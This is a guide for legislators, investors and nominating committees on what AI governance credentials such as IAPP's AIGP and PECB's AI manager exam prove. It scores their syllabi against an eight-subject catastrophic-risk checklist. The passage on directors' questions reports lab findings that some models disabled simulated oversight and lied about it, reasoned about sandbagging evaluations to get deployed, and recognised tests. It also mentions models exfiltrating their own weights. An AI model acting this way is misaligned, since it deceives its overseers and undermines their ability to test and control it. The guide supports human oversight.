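# AI governance certifications and director AI courses: what they test and whether they cover catastrophic risk

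## The kinds of AI governance credential and what each one proves

AI governance credentials are qualifications in how organisations should manage artificial intelligence, including who makes the decisions, which risks to look for, and which laws and standards apply. Professional bodies, standards trainers and business schools sell them to managers, auditors, consultants and company directors. Some require a supervised exam and years of experience, while others require only attendance.

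Legislators, investors and nominating committees (the directors who propose new directors) may have to rely on AI governance certificates. A legislator might be drafting a rule about who may sit on the board of a frontier AI developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. An investor might want a competent person in a board seat, and a nominating committee might be comparing candidates. They all need to work out what each certificate is evidence of.

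In plain terms, catastrophic risk is the risk that an AI model contributes to mass death, very large-scale damage or loss of human control over AI. Legal definitions are narrower and differ from one another.

A director's part in managing that risk is oversight. Directors appoint the chief executive, approve the largest decisions and question the managers who carry them out, but they do not run tests. If staff report that a new model gives no serious help to someone building a biological weapon, a director should ask who did the testing, how hard they tried to make the model misbehave, and what management will do if the finding turns out to be wrong. The director then has to judge whether the answers are good enough, perhaps with a launch date close and a chief executive who wants to move on. A credential can be evidence of the knowledge behind such questions, but having that knowledge doesn't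 guarantee the ability to ask them and insist on an answer.

### Four things with similar names

The words "certificate" and "certification" cover at least four different things.

| | Who assesses | What they assess | Does it expire? | Can the issuer withdraw it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certification of persons (ISO/IEC 17024) | A certification body, independently of any one course | A person's competence for a defined job | Yes, unless the holder renews | Yes |
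| Certificate programme (ASTM E2659) | The organisation that ran the course | Whether the learner achieved the course's aims | Usually not | No |
| Attendance certificate | Nobody | Presence, sometimes participation | Usually not | No |
| Certification of an organisation (ISO/IEC 17021-1) | Auditors from an outside certification body | A company's management system | Yes, normally after three years | Yes |

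Certification of persons is the most demanding credential for an individual. ISO (2026), the international standards organisation, published the third edition of its standard for bodies that certify people in March. The standard defines competence as the ability to apply knowledge and skills "to achieve intended results", and a certified person as someone who has met the requirements and continues to meet them.

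Much of a certification's value depends on how the certifier designs the exam. The public draft of the new edition (ISO, 2025) requires a job analysis, in which the certifier lists the tasks of the job, works out what competence each task needs, and matches the exam to that list. Anyone who decides whether to certify a candidate must not have helped train or examine that candidate. A certifier that also sells training must treat this as a threat to its impartiality and show how it keeps training and certification separate.

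Certification is therefore always for a particular job. A sound certificate for AI project managers is evidence of competence in managing AI projects. A certificate's relevance to a board seat depends on whether the certifier has analysed a director's job. ISO acknowledges in the introduction to the 2026 edition that other forms of qualification suit some situations better.

In a certificate programme, the same organisation teaches the course and sets the test, which checks whether learners picked up what the course set out to teach. ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Certificate Programs* (2024) treats that link between test and course as the defining feature. The holder has no continuing duties to breach, so the issuer cannot revoke the certificate. A good course with an honest test may well teach a director more than cramming for an exam would, but the certificate is evidence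 only that the holder met the course's own aims on the day of the test.

Requiring directors to pass such a test would also give it a more serious use than many providers design it for. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence, the US body that sets standards for credentialing organisations, says in *Defining Features of Quality Certification and Assessment-Based Certificate Programs* (2010) that when a provider promotes its certificate for regulatory purposes or hiring decisions, the test should follow accepted measurement principles, be legally defensible and take place under secure supervision. An unsupervised online quiz would not meet that standard.

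An attendance certificate shows that someone attended a course. According to the Institute for Credentialing Excellence, it does not indicate that the person learned what the course was meant to teach. The term "certificate of completion" is used for course certificates whether or not they require a test.

A credential's title can indicate which kind it is. By the Institute's convention, people who pass a certification are "Certified in" a subject and may put letters after their names, while people who finish a certificate programme have a "Certificate in" it and get no letters. PECB, a company that offers both, makes the same distinction in a footnote to its *Certified Artificial Intelligence Manager Candidate Handbook* (2026). There, "certified" refers to ISO/IEC 17024 and "certificate holder" to ASTM E2659, and certificate holders are "not certified, licensed, accredited, or registered"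 to practise an occupation. But this is a convention among careful providers, so the word "certified" in a title isn't reliable evidence of a certification until someone has checked the credential itself.

### When the certificate belongs to the company

Companies also hold certificates, which people misread more than any other kind. To issue one, the certifier audits the company's management system. ANSI's *ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015* lists the standards these auditors work from, including ISO/IEC 42001, which covers the policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI (its AI management system). The certificate follows a three-year cycle, and European Accreditation's *Question 51.7 Certification Documents and Consistency with Recertification Cycle* (2026) requires certifiers who had been issuing one-year certificates to show the full cycle's end date. Auditors return at least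 once each calendar year during the cycle, according to training material from the International Accreditation Service (IAS, 2021).

In January 2025 Anthropic (2025) announced that it had gained this certification from the certifier Schellman. The company described it as independent validation of its framework for identifying, assessing and mitigating risks. That description is about Anthropic's procedures and doesn't mention any member of its board.

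The audit can reach the directors indirectly, to a degree. Under the *Assessment Checklist for ISO/IEC 17021-1:2015 + ISO/IEC 17021-3:2017*, which a Philippine accreditation bureau uses, auditors examine internal audits, management reviews and management's responsibility for policies, so they may read papers that went to senior people. But auditors work from samples, which they must disclose in the report, and they never examine a director's understanding. The certificate also may not cover the whole business. The one AWS, Amazon's cloud company, announced in November 2024 covered four named services.

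A candidate's CV might say "chaired the risk committee of an ISO 42001-certified developer", but the developer would hold the same certificate if the candidate had contributed nothing or had joined after the audit. Company and personal certifications are easy to confuse because they share a number. PECB certifies individuals as "ISO/IEC 42001 Lead Auditor" if they pass an exam in auditing AI management systems and have the required experience. "ISO 42001 certified" on a CV might therefore refer to the person or to a former employer.

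### Who checks the issuer

Accreditation is formal recognition by an outside authority that a certifying body is competent and impartial. The accreditor IAS checks that a certifier's exams are fair, reliable and matched to the occupation, and that the certifier avoids conflicts of interest, according to its *Personnel Certification Bodies*. Accreditors can also withdraw this recognition. The transition policy of IAS (2026) requires certifiers to pass an assessment against the new edition of ISO/IEC 17024 by 27 March 2029. IAS will suspend any that miss the date, and cancel their accreditation if they do not correct the problem within six months. Accreditors in different countries accept one another's work through an international arrangement. A new body, Global Accreditation Cooperation, took over the arrangement in January 2026, according to UKAS's *Transition to the Global ACI MRA Mark*.

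A reader cannot tell from the word "accredited" which kind of credential is on offer. ANAB's *Personnel Credentialing* describes separate US accreditation programmes for certifiers, under ISO/IEC 17024, and for certificate issuers, under the ASTM standard. Accreditation also has a scope. A certifier might be accredited for a long-established information security exam but not for an AI exam launched last year, and still show the same logo on every page of its website. A claim to comply with a standard is weaker than accreditation. PECB states that its AI manager scheme complies with the 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17024, and separately that several bodies accredit PECB. The reader must look up whether any of those accreditations covers this scheme.

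### Reading the exam

The most useful single document about any exam is its blueprint, the published list of subjects with the number or share of questions for each. PECB's AI manager exam has 80 multiple-choice questions in five domains:

| Domain | Questions |
|---|---|
| AI foundations, strategy and opportunity management | 22 |
| AI governance, policy and risk management | 23 |
| Prompt engineering, decision intelligence and Power BI (a Microsoft tool for charts and dashboards) | 18 |
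| Foundations of AI-driven automation | 10 |
| Large language models and generative AI | 7 |

The pass mark is 70%, or 56 questions, and 57 questions cover subjects other than governance and risk. If the 70% applies to the total, as PECB's single figure suggests, a candidate could get every governance and risk question wrong and still pass by answering at least 56 of the other 57 correctly. That is unlikely, but each question has only three options, so a candidate who guessed on every question in that domain would get about seven or eight right and would then need about 85% on the rest. A pass is therefore weak evidence that a candidate knows any one subject in the blueprint, including the one the reader cares about.

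Some certifiers, such as PECB, set the pass mark as a plain percentage. Others use a scaled score because they run several versions of an exam that differ slightly in difficulty. They convert the number of correct answers to a common scale, so 52 correct on a hard version and 56 on an easier one might both become 700 out of 1,000. A scaled pass mark of 700 therefore does not mean 70% of answers were correct. In either form, how the certifier chose the pass mark matters more than the figure itself. The Institute for Credentialing Excellence expects trained people to base the pass mark on the performance of someone who has the competence in question, and a round number may or may not be based on that.

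PECB supervises its exam but lets candidates consult the course materials and their own course notes, and sets no limit on retakes. Candidates can sit the exam without taking the course, but because they may consult its materials, the exam is tied more closely to the course than one would expect of an independent assessment. IAS's claim that a personnel certification "proves what you can do" is too generous for a multiple-choice exam. ISO's definition of an examination also allows oral, practical and observed tests, which could assess how a candidate deals with an evasive chief executive in person, a skill that choosing among three printed answers cannot test.

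A credential's entry conditions can prove more about its holder than the exam does. Two PECB titles require this same exam. The "Provisional Manager" needs no experience, while the full "Manager" needs five years of professional experience, including two in AI, along with 300 hours of project work and two references. PECB's list of intended holders includes "program directors" and "department directors", but these are managers, and the list does not mention board members.

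PECB's certifications last three years. To renew, holders pay an annual fee and report hours of continuing professional development, which can include project work, training, private study or attending conferences. PECB's *ISO/IEC 42001 Certification Scheme* sets the hours required over three years, which range from none for provisional grades to 60 for a manager and 270 for the "Master" grade. Holders must name people who can vouch for the work. They do not have to retake the exam, so renewal is evidence that someone stayed active in the field, but weak evidence that they kept up with it. A holder who misses the hours or the fee faces a 12-month suspension and then revocation. PECB can also suspend a holder over serious complaints and revoke a certification for breaches of its code of ethics, but this depends on someone making a complaint.

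### Placing a credential

Five questions are enough to classify almost any credential a candidate presents: who issues it, who checks the issuer, what is tested, who may take it, and what causes it to lapse or be revoked.

In an invented case, a nominee for the board of a frontier developer has the letters CABA after her name, for "Certified AI Board Adviser". The issuer is the Northgate Institute, which also teaches the required two-day course. Northgate's website carries an accreditor's logo, but the accreditor's public register lists only Northgate's certificate in financial reporting. The test has 30 questions and no published blueprint. The course has sessions on strategy, regulation and reputation, but none on what a dangerous model might do. Anyone who pays the fee may enter. The credential has no expiry date and cannot be revoked, so it would end only if Northgate closed.

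Despite the title and the letters, this is an unaccredited certificate programme. The nominating committee has learned that the nominee spent two days on the subject and passed a short test. That is worth knowing, but the committee still has nearly all of its interview to do. Her CV also mentions her four years on the board of a company with ISO/IEC 42001 certification. That certification isn't evidence of what she knows, because the auditors were testing the company.

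## How to check a syllabus for catastrophic risk

An exam blueprint or course outline shows what a provider teaches. To find out whether that includes catastrophic risk, a reader needs a second list to compare it with. The coverage checklist has eight subjects:

1. AI help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, and with cyberattacks
2. Loss of control, including models that deceive people or evade oversight
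3. AI that speeds up AI research, and models that a company uses internally before release
4. Tests for dangerous capabilities and their limits, including models that recognise a test
5. Safety frameworks and decisions to halt
6. Protection of model weights from theft
7. Legal duties specific to frontier developers
8. Judgement about unlikely but extreme losses

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it must do when a model reaches them. Model weights are the numbers adjusted during training. They determine how a model turns inputs into outputs, so anyone who copies the weights has the model.

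The checklist's subjects come from a California law, a European code of practice and an international scientific review. No issuer or regulator has endorsed the checklist, and the scores are this reference's own interpretation of published outlines.

### Where the subjects come from

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, defines catastrophic risk by the size of the harm and by what the model does. The risk must be foreseeable and material, and the harm must be the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

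- give expert-level help in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- without meaningful human oversight, carry out a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it
- evade the control of its developer or user

*What is California's AI safety law*, from the think tank Brookings, describes the first threshold as fifty deaths, but serious injuries count too. A fall in share value, however large, does not count as property damage.

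The law's heaviest duties fall on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. Brookings puts the number at five to eight companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. Each must publish a safety framework that describes its approach to ten matters, most of which correspond directly to a checklist subject:

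| What the framework must describe | Checklist subject |
|---|---|
| Use of national and international standards and industry best practice | 5 |
| Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | 4, 5 |
| Safeguards that follow from the assessments | 5 |
| Review of assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively inside the company | 3, 5 |
| Use of outside assessors | 4 |
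| When and how the company updates the framework | 5 |
| Security of unreleased model weights | 6 |
| Response to critical safety incidents | 7 |
| Internal governance to make sure all this happens | 5 |
| Risks from internal use, including a model that gets round oversight | 2, 3 |

The EU's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) lists four systemic risks that every developer who signs must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Signing is voluntary, and developers do it to show that they comply with the AI Act (European Commission, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*). In 2025 CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, called the Code's safety chapter the clearest account so far of how the EU expects frontier developers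 to test and secure their models.

SB 53 covers a cyberattack only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight, while the Code also covers models that make hacking easier for people. The checklist follows the Code here, because a board would have to deal with either kind of attack.

The checklist leaves out harmful manipulation, which the Code describes as distorting the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or powerful decision-makers. It is left out because SB 53's definition has no equivalent and the route from manipulation to mass death or very large damage is indirect. This choice is debatable, and a reader who disagrees can add it as a ninth subject and score out of 18.

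The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is a scientific review written with guidance from more than 100 experts. It draws on evidence published before December 2025. Models have become more capable since then, so its findings about what they can do are best read as a minimum.

### What a director must be able to ask

The checklist requires enough technical knowledge of each subject to ask a useful question and recognise a poor answer. If a director asks "Is the model safe?", management can answer "Yes, it passed our tests." The director has to know what a test can miss to question that answer.

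A board may have to decide whether to launch a model without clear evidence of whether it would help people make weapons. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers added safeguards to new models because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic did so with Claude Opus 4, although it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached the relevant threshold. A director should ask who the model helps, and compared with what. Saving an expert an hour is different from getting a novice past a step they could not have solved with an internet search. Testers often use harmless stand-in tasks, partly because realistic ones could breach weapons treaties, so the director should also ask how closely those tasks resembled the real ones. In one cybersecurity competition, an AI agent found 77% of the vulnerabilities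 in real software, so the director should ask whether releasing a model would help attackers more than defenders.

Loss of control is harder to discuss because experts disagree about whether it is plausible. In laboratory experiments, models told to achieve a goal "at all costs" disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about it. Bengio and colleagues judged in February 2026 that the systems they reviewed could not yet cause a real loss of control, though the relevant abilities were improving. They say it would require a model with the necessary abilities, a tendency to use them harmfully, and a setting that gives it the opportunity. Management has the most direct control over the setting, so a director should ask what the model can do without a person's approval, which systems it can reach, and how staff would notice if it got around their monitoring.

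A board that reviews only launches may never discuss the company's strongest model. According to Bengio and colleagues, leading developers have internal systems more capable than anything they offer the public. Under SB 53, "deploy" means making a model available to a third party, so staff could use a model for a year without triggering the public report that the law requires at deployment. The law separately requires large developers to send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. The Code lists the ability to automate AI research as a possible source of systemic risk. A director should ask which unreleased models staff use, what checks the company ran before giving them access, and how much of the work on the next model is now done by AI without close human review.

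Tests for dangerous capabilities have become less reliable as models have become better at telling tests from real use. In one evaluation described by Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI's o3 produced reasoning about whether to "purposely sabotage ourselves to get deployed", a form of deliberate underperformance that researchers call sandbagging. Results can be equally misleading when testers don't try hard enough. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to try at least as hard to draw out a dangerous ability as a realistic misuser would, and give 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most evaluations. Directors need to know that models can recognise tests so that they can ask whether anyone looked for signs of it. They should also ask how long the testers had and whether they tested a version without safeguards as well.

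Bengio and colleagues found that twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, but that there is no established way to check, before release, a developer's decision that a risk is acceptable. The code by Samwald and colleagues allows signatories to proceed only if they have judged the risks acceptable, but each company writes and justifies its own criteria. SB 53 penalises a large developer for breaking its own framework, but sets no level of risk at which the developer must stop. Much therefore depends on whether directors are willing to hold management to the framework. They should ask which result would have stopped the launch, whether the company wrote that down before testing, and whether it has changed the threshold since. If the company has made a material change to its framework, SB 53 gives it 30 days to publish the new version with a justification.

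Theft of the weights would make many of the other safeguards irrelevant. As with publicly released weights, the developer could not recall a stolen copy, and outsiders could strip out its safeguards more easily. Samwald and colleagues require signatories to defend against insiders, including a model that copies out its own weights, and against outside attackers comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. A hostile government could spend far more. The questions for management are which attackers the company can keep out today, who outside the company has checked this, and how many people can reach the weights.

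A director should know which legal duties bind the company, including any that fall on the board, and ask who decides that an event is reportable and how soon the board would hear of it. California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025). It gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The EU Code of Practice allows two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach and ten for a death. A company may have to meet both sets of deadlines. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI have signed the Code, while xAI has signed only the safety chapter and Meta is not on the European Commission's list. The AI Act applies whether or not a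 company signs, and the Commission was to begin enforcing its rules for new general-purpose models in 2026 and for existing ones in 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025).

The eighth subject is mostly a way of thinking about unlikely but severe outcomes. Many organisations rank risks by multiplying a likelihood score from 1 to 5 by an impact score from 1 to 5. A near-certain nuisance scores 5 × 1 = 5 and a very unlikely catastrophe scores 1 × 5 = 5, so they rank equally. Samwald and colleagues require estimates of both probability and severity but accept ones as rough as "unlikely" and "high". The company's own losses are also a poor guide, because much of the harm would fall on outsiders. SB 53's maximum penalty of $1 million per violation is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company large enough to face the law's heaviest duties. A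 director should ask what the worst plausible outcome is, who would bear it, and whether the decision would still be right if the probability were ten times higher than management's estimate.

### Scoring an outline

Each subject scores 0 if the published outline has nothing on it, 1 if a general heading could include it, and 2 if the outline names it. The maximum total is 16. If a subject has several parts, the outline only needs to name one to score 2, so a line on biological weapons scores 2 for subject 1 even if the outline omits cyberattacks. A line that lists only "the EU AI Act" scores 1 for subject 7, because the Act covers many other kinds of AI, but a line on the Act's duties for general-purpose models with systemic risk scores 2.

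The score covers only what the outline includes. A separate note records whether the provider examines the subject and, if so, whether it tests recall or judgement. A recall question might ask for the meaning of "sandbagging". A judgement question might describe a test team that had three days and found nothing, with the launch due on Friday, and ask what the board should do. Multiple-choice exams can include judgement questions, so the format alone does not show which kind an exam uses. If the provider publishes no sample questions or description of the exam, the note reads "not stated".

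Three invented syllabus lines show how the scoring works.

| Syllabus line | Scores above 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|
| A. "AI risk management: identifying, assessing and mitigating risks" | Subjects 1, 2, 4 and 8: 1 each | 4 |
| B. "Securing AI: data poisoning, prompt injection and theft of model weights" | Subject 6: 2 | 2 |
| C. "Case exercise: the board decides whether to release a model that may help novices make a biological weapon and sometimes recognises tests" | Subjects 1, 4 and 5: 2 each; subject 8: 1 | 7 |

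Line A names none of the subjects on the checklist, but a teacher could cover four of them under it. Line B is about attacks on AI systems, such as tampering with training data or hiding instructions in text that a model reads. It doesn't count towards subject 1, which is about attacks that use AI. Line C names three subjects, and if the provider marks the exercise, it counts as a test of judgement on all three.

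If these lines made up a whole syllabus, each subject's score would be its highest on any line. Subjects 1, 4, 5 and 6 would score 2, subjects 2 and 8 would score 1, and subjects 3 and 7 would score 0. The total would be 10 out of 16, with four subjects named. The number of named subjects should always accompany the total, because vague outlines score higher than they should. A syllabus with the single heading "AI risks, controls and regulation" might score 1 on every subject, for a total of 8, without naming any of them.

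A score can also understate what a course covers. A teacher may spend an afternoon on biological weapons under the heading "emerging risks", but the course would score only a 1. An outline can't show how well anyone teaches, and a subject that scores a 2 may get only one exam question. Two careful readers may also disagree about whether a subject deserves a 1. In line C, one might decide that a model that recognises tests implies loss of control and give subject 2 a 1, while another would give it a 0. A gap of one or two points between credentials therefore means little unless it comes from subjects that one outline names and the other omits.

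## The IAPP's AI Governance Professional exam

The International Association of Privacy Professionals (IAPP), a non-profit founded in 2000, awards the title Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional (AIGP) to people who pass its multiple-choice exam. Its main field is still privacy. All five members of the executive committee that IAPP (2026) announced in February have "privacy" in their job titles, at companies such as Mastercard and General Motors. One of the new board members heads OpenAI's privacy legal team.

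### From six parts to four domains

IAPP released its first outline of the exam's subjects in 2023. The outline had six parts and gave no question counts. IAPP (2024) announced the exam in March 2024, and the first candidates took it on 4 April at the association's privacy conference. By then the outline had seven domains.

In February 2025 the association cut the seven domains to four. According to IAPP's *Q1 2025 Annual Updates*, it removed the history of AI, material it considered too technical, laws not yet adopted, and the entire domain "Contemplating ongoing issues and concerns". IAPP's *AIGP Body of Knowledge and Exam Blueprint* (2025) lists a focus on "practical responsibilities, not theoretical questions" as one of the exam developers' aims.

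Whether a question is theoretical depends on the company. A retailer that licenses a chatbot will never have to judge whether its next model could evade human oversight, but a frontier developer's board might have to soon. Deleting the domain moved the exam closer to the daily work of a compliance office, but it may not have removed anything such a board needs, since the domain's title doesn't suggest that it covered catastrophic risk.

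Version 2.1 took effect on 2 February 2026. IAPP's *Artificial Intelligence Governance Professional* lists three changes: the part on the EU AI Act now also covers AI laws passed elsewhere, the word "system" appears alongside "model", and some entries have new examples. The IAPP otherwise kept the 2025 edition, which is the source of the quotations below.

### Sitting the exam and keeping the title

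IAPP's *AIGP Exam* page, where candidates buy a place, lists the current fee and exam time. IAPP's *The AIGP Candidate Handbook* (2024) gives the scoring rules and entry conditions.

| | |
|---|---|
| Questions | 100, of which 85 count towards the score |
| Time | 2 hours 45 minutes, plus a 15-minute break |
| Pass mark | 300 on a scale from 100 to 500 |
| Fee | $649 for members, $799 for others |
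| Entry conditions | None |
| Term | Two years |
| Renewal | 20 credits of continuing education; non-members also pay $250 |

The pass mark is a scaled score. A board of subject experts uses statistical analysis to set the number of correct answers needed to pass, but IAPP does not give that number in the handbook.

The AIGP has most of the features of a certification of persons. The experts who wrote the exam did not write the association's training course, candidates sit the exam under supervision at a test centre or online, and the title can lapse. But the AIGP lacks outside accreditation. IAPP's *ANAB Accreditation* lists four privacy credentials that the US accreditor ANAB recognises under ISO/IEC 17024, and the AIGP is not among them. IAPP's *Candidate Handbook* states that ANAB has not accredited it. This is easy to miss because the AIGP's own handbook mentions the impartiality on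 which "our reputation and accreditation rely", although the association's accreditation is for other exams.

The credential has no entry conditions, so a student could earn it, and holding it is not evidence of any experience. IAPP's *AIGP Study Guide* (2026) recommends at least 30 hours of preparation, which is less than one working week. IAPP's *AIGP* web page says the credential "demonstrates competency in AI development", while the study guide promises "a fundamental understanding of AI governance". The study guide's description is much closer to what an exam of this kind can support.

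Holders must earn credits to renew their certification. Most events earn one credit per hour, up to 12 per event, so two conferences can meet the whole requirement. Holders can also earn up to seven credits per term for work, including red-teaming exercises and membership of an AI governance or ethics board. They report outside activities themselves, subject to random audits. The AIGP handbook gives three grounds for revocation: an unpaid maintenance fee, an unpaid membership fee, and missing credits that the holder hasn't made up by the end of the next term.

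IAPP's pages about the credential do not list the number of holders. AlgeriaTech News attributes a figure of "fewer than 4,000" to a 2025 IAPP report. The 2024 launch announcement gave a similar figure, over 4,000, but this was the number of people who had signed up for training before the exam existed.

### What a candidate must do

The blueprint divides each domain into competencies, and each competency into performance indicators, which are the tasks that questions can test. It sets a minimum and maximum number of questions for each domain and competency. The midpoints of the four domain ranges add up to 85, the number of scored questions.

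Domain I, on the foundations of AI governance, has 16 to 20 questions. Candidates must know what AI is and what kinds of harm it can do. They must also be able to assign responsibilities within an organisation, train its staff, and write policies that cover AI systems, including those from outside suppliers, from the first proposal to monitoring after launch.

Domain II covers laws and standards and has 19 to 23 questions. Candidates must understand how existing law on privacy, intellectual property, discrimination, consumer protection and product liability applies to AI. The domain also covers the EU AI Act's risk categories and penalties, the OECD's principles, the risk management framework from the US standards institute NIST, and ISO/IEC 42001. Privacy law is a separate competency, with four to six questions in the 2025 edition.

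Domain III has 21 to 25 questions on governing the development of a system. They cover defining its purpose, reviewing an impact assessment, checking that the company may lawfully use the training data, planning tests and deciding whether the system is ready for release. The examples of release preparation are writing a model card (a short public description of the model) and meeting conformity requirements, which are both mainly about having the right documents. The board of a frontier AI company may face its hardest release decisions when the documents are complete but the test results are ambiguous.

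Domain IV also has 21 to 25 questions and covers deployment and use. Much of it is about how a company chooses a system, often from a supplier. The candidate compares types of model, looks for risks in the vendor's contract, assesses the likely impact, and arranges monitoring and user training. One indicator covers companies that deploy their own models and includes higher legal liability among its examples.

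The verb at the start of each indicator shows how difficult its questions will be. IAPP takes the levels from Bloom's taxonomy, which ranks six kinds of thinking from remembering facts to creating original work. The association says its questions mostly test the "remember/understand" and "apply/analyze" levels. Some questions may be harder, and about 30% of the exam is based on case studies, according to the 2024 handbook, so it tests more than memory. But its aim is to test whether candidates can apply good practice, while a director often has to judge whether managers have applied it well enough. That work is closer to the next level, "evaluate", which IAPP's chart explains as justifying a stand or decision, with verbs such as "defend", "judge" and "critique".

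The study guide's three sample questions are relatively easy. One asks what makes a system explainable, and the options include "understandable to human beings". Another asks about the main purpose of an AI impact assessment, with return on investment, benefits and harms, computing power, and design components as the options. The third asks the candidate to pick three of five measurements to track once a model is in use, with no credit for a partly correct answer. A random guess has a one in ten chance of being right on that question and a one in four chance on the others.

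A candidate could answer the second question correctly and still be unprepared to read an impact assessment as a director. In a board-level version, the product team might have written the assessment itself, found the risk of misuse to be low, and consulted no one who knows how attackers work. The candidate would then have to explain what the board should require before relying on that finding.

### The coverage score

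Read against the coverage checklist, the AIGP outline scores 8 out of 16, with no subject named.

| Checklist subject | Nearest wording in the outline | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Weapons and cyberattacks | "potential for harm or misuse" | 1 |
| 2. Loss of control | "misalignment with objectives", as an example of a harm | 1 |
| 3. AI-driven AI research and internal use | Issues for a company deploying its own model | 1 |
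| 4. Tests for dangerous capabilities | Red teaming, threat modelling and security testing | 1 |
| 5. Safety frameworks and decisions to halt | A policy to "deactivate or localize" a model | 1 |
| 6. Theft of model weights | Security policies for AI | 1 |
| 7. Duties specific to frontier developers | "distinct requirements for general purpose AI models" | 1 |
| 8. Unlikely but extreme losses | A matrix of the probability and severity of harms | 1 |

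The AIGP outline is detailed, but mostly on topics other than catastrophic risk. An outline with one vague heading on catastrophic risk could get the same score. The exam is supervised and mostly tests recall and application.

Subject 2 gets a 1 because the outline mentions "misalignment with objectives" but not models that deceive people or evade oversight. In AI safety, misalignment means that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, which is one way a company could lose control of it. But the outline's phrase also describes a recruitment tool that favours applicants who resemble existing staff.

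The outline comes closest to covering frontier developers in its line on general-purpose models. The AI Act places some duties on nearly every company that offers such a model, such as giving technical information to the businesses that build on it, and adds heavier duties for models with systemic risk. An exam question about only the lighter duties would satisfy the indicator. The material version 2.1 added on other countries' laws could include California's SB 53, but that too supports only a score of 1.

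Red teaming is attacking one's own system to find its weaknesses, and threat modelling is working out who might attack or misuse it and how. Frontier developers use both to learn whether a model would help someone build a weapon, but a bank can also use them to check whether its chatbot reveals customers' details. The outline lists them as periodic checks on "performance, reliability and safety" and does not mention dangerous capabilities or models that can detect when they are being tested.

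The deactivation policy applies "as necessary", and the two examples are regulatory requirements and performance issues. Directors benefit from knowing that a company needs a working way to switch a system off. But before anyone outside the company uses the model, a safety framework also has to specify what would stop a launch.

The 1 point for subject 3 is the hardest to justify. Nothing in the outline suggests AI that speeds up AI research, and the point depends on reading "deploying its own proprietary AI model" to include use by the developer's own staff. A stricter reader would give subject 3 a 0, for a total of 7. A more generous reader might count misalignment, general-purpose models and deactivation as named, for a total of 11. Even then, the outline would not name weapons, internal use, tests for dangerous capabilities, stolen weights or extreme losses.

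The question ranges give an idea of how much of the exam the closest lines take up, assuming the question writers spread questions evenly across the indicators under each competency. IAPP says only that questions may come from any topic listed.

Competency I.A, on what AI is and why it needs governance, has 4 to 6 questions across four indicators, or 1 to 1.5 per indicator. Types of harm would therefore get about one question, and misalignment is only one of the examples listed under that indicator. Competency II.C, on AI-specific laws, has 6 to 8 questions across six indicators, so general-purpose models would also get about one. Based on the 2025 edition's ranges, the two indicators that mention red teaming would get about three questions in total, and the deactivation policy would get one or two.

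Together these make up roughly six to eight of the 85 scored questions. A candidate who got all eight wrong and everything else right would still have 77 correct answers, or about 91%, and would pass unless the undisclosed pass mark is higher. It may also be possible to answer all eight correctly without knowing anything about catastrophic risk.

Candidates also receive a percentage score for each section of the exam, and a nominating committee could ask to see these scores. They would show whether a nominee was weak on law, for example, but no section is narrow enough to show what the nominee knows about dangerous models.

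The description of IAPP's official textbook, *AI Governance* (2026, 388 pages), lists ten topics. Catastrophic risk is not one of them, though "Agents and emerging technologies" and "Cybersecurity threats and resilience" could both include checklist subjects.

### What a pass is worth to a frontier board

IAPP's published material on the exam has no evidence that people who pass do better work afterwards than people who fail. *AIGP Certification*, a guide from the training vendor Training Camp, cites an IAPP salary survey in which holders earned 26% more than people without a certification. Employers may pay more because the exam teaches something useful, or because people who are already senior and ambitious are more likely to take it. The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, and neither would be evidence about directors.

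*Understanding And Assessing Professional Credentials And Training*, the association's own advice to buyers, suggests asking whether an exam assesses experience and competence "or merely retention of knowledge", and whether a third party has accredited the credential. The AIGP exam's case studies require more than memory, but nobody checks candidates' experience, and no third party has accredited the credential.

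The IAPP says the exam supplies core knowledge for anyone who adopts or manages AI, and acknowledges that the exam does not cover "every niche". This is a reasonable defence. The 2024 handbook recommends the credential to people in compliance, risk management, law, data science and project management, among others, and does not mention directors. Most of these people will never work for a frontier developer, and an exam that gave a quarter of its questions to weapons and loss of control would serve nearly all candidates worse.

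Some people in the profession would also resist giving catastrophic risk more room. In *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published in December 2026, Ashley Casovan, who runs the IAPP center, writes that a panel at the association's European congress had to distinguish catastrophic risk from "high-risk" AI, and that participants worried that fear of the first could overshadow current problems. "High-risk" is a legal category in the AI Act that includes systems used in areas such as recruitment and credit. A syllabus that covers every rule for high-risk systems may therefore not cover models that might help someone make a weapon.

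IAPP's staff do follow frontier risks. Two days after Casovan's article, the association published Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC*, which describes proposals to regulate AI that speeds up AI research. It covers bills that would require reports on how far developers have automated their research, and plans for risk assessments during training and internal use. A certificate holder who reads such articles may know a good deal about subject 3. But reading can earn at most five of the 20 renewal credits, and no one tests holders on what they read.

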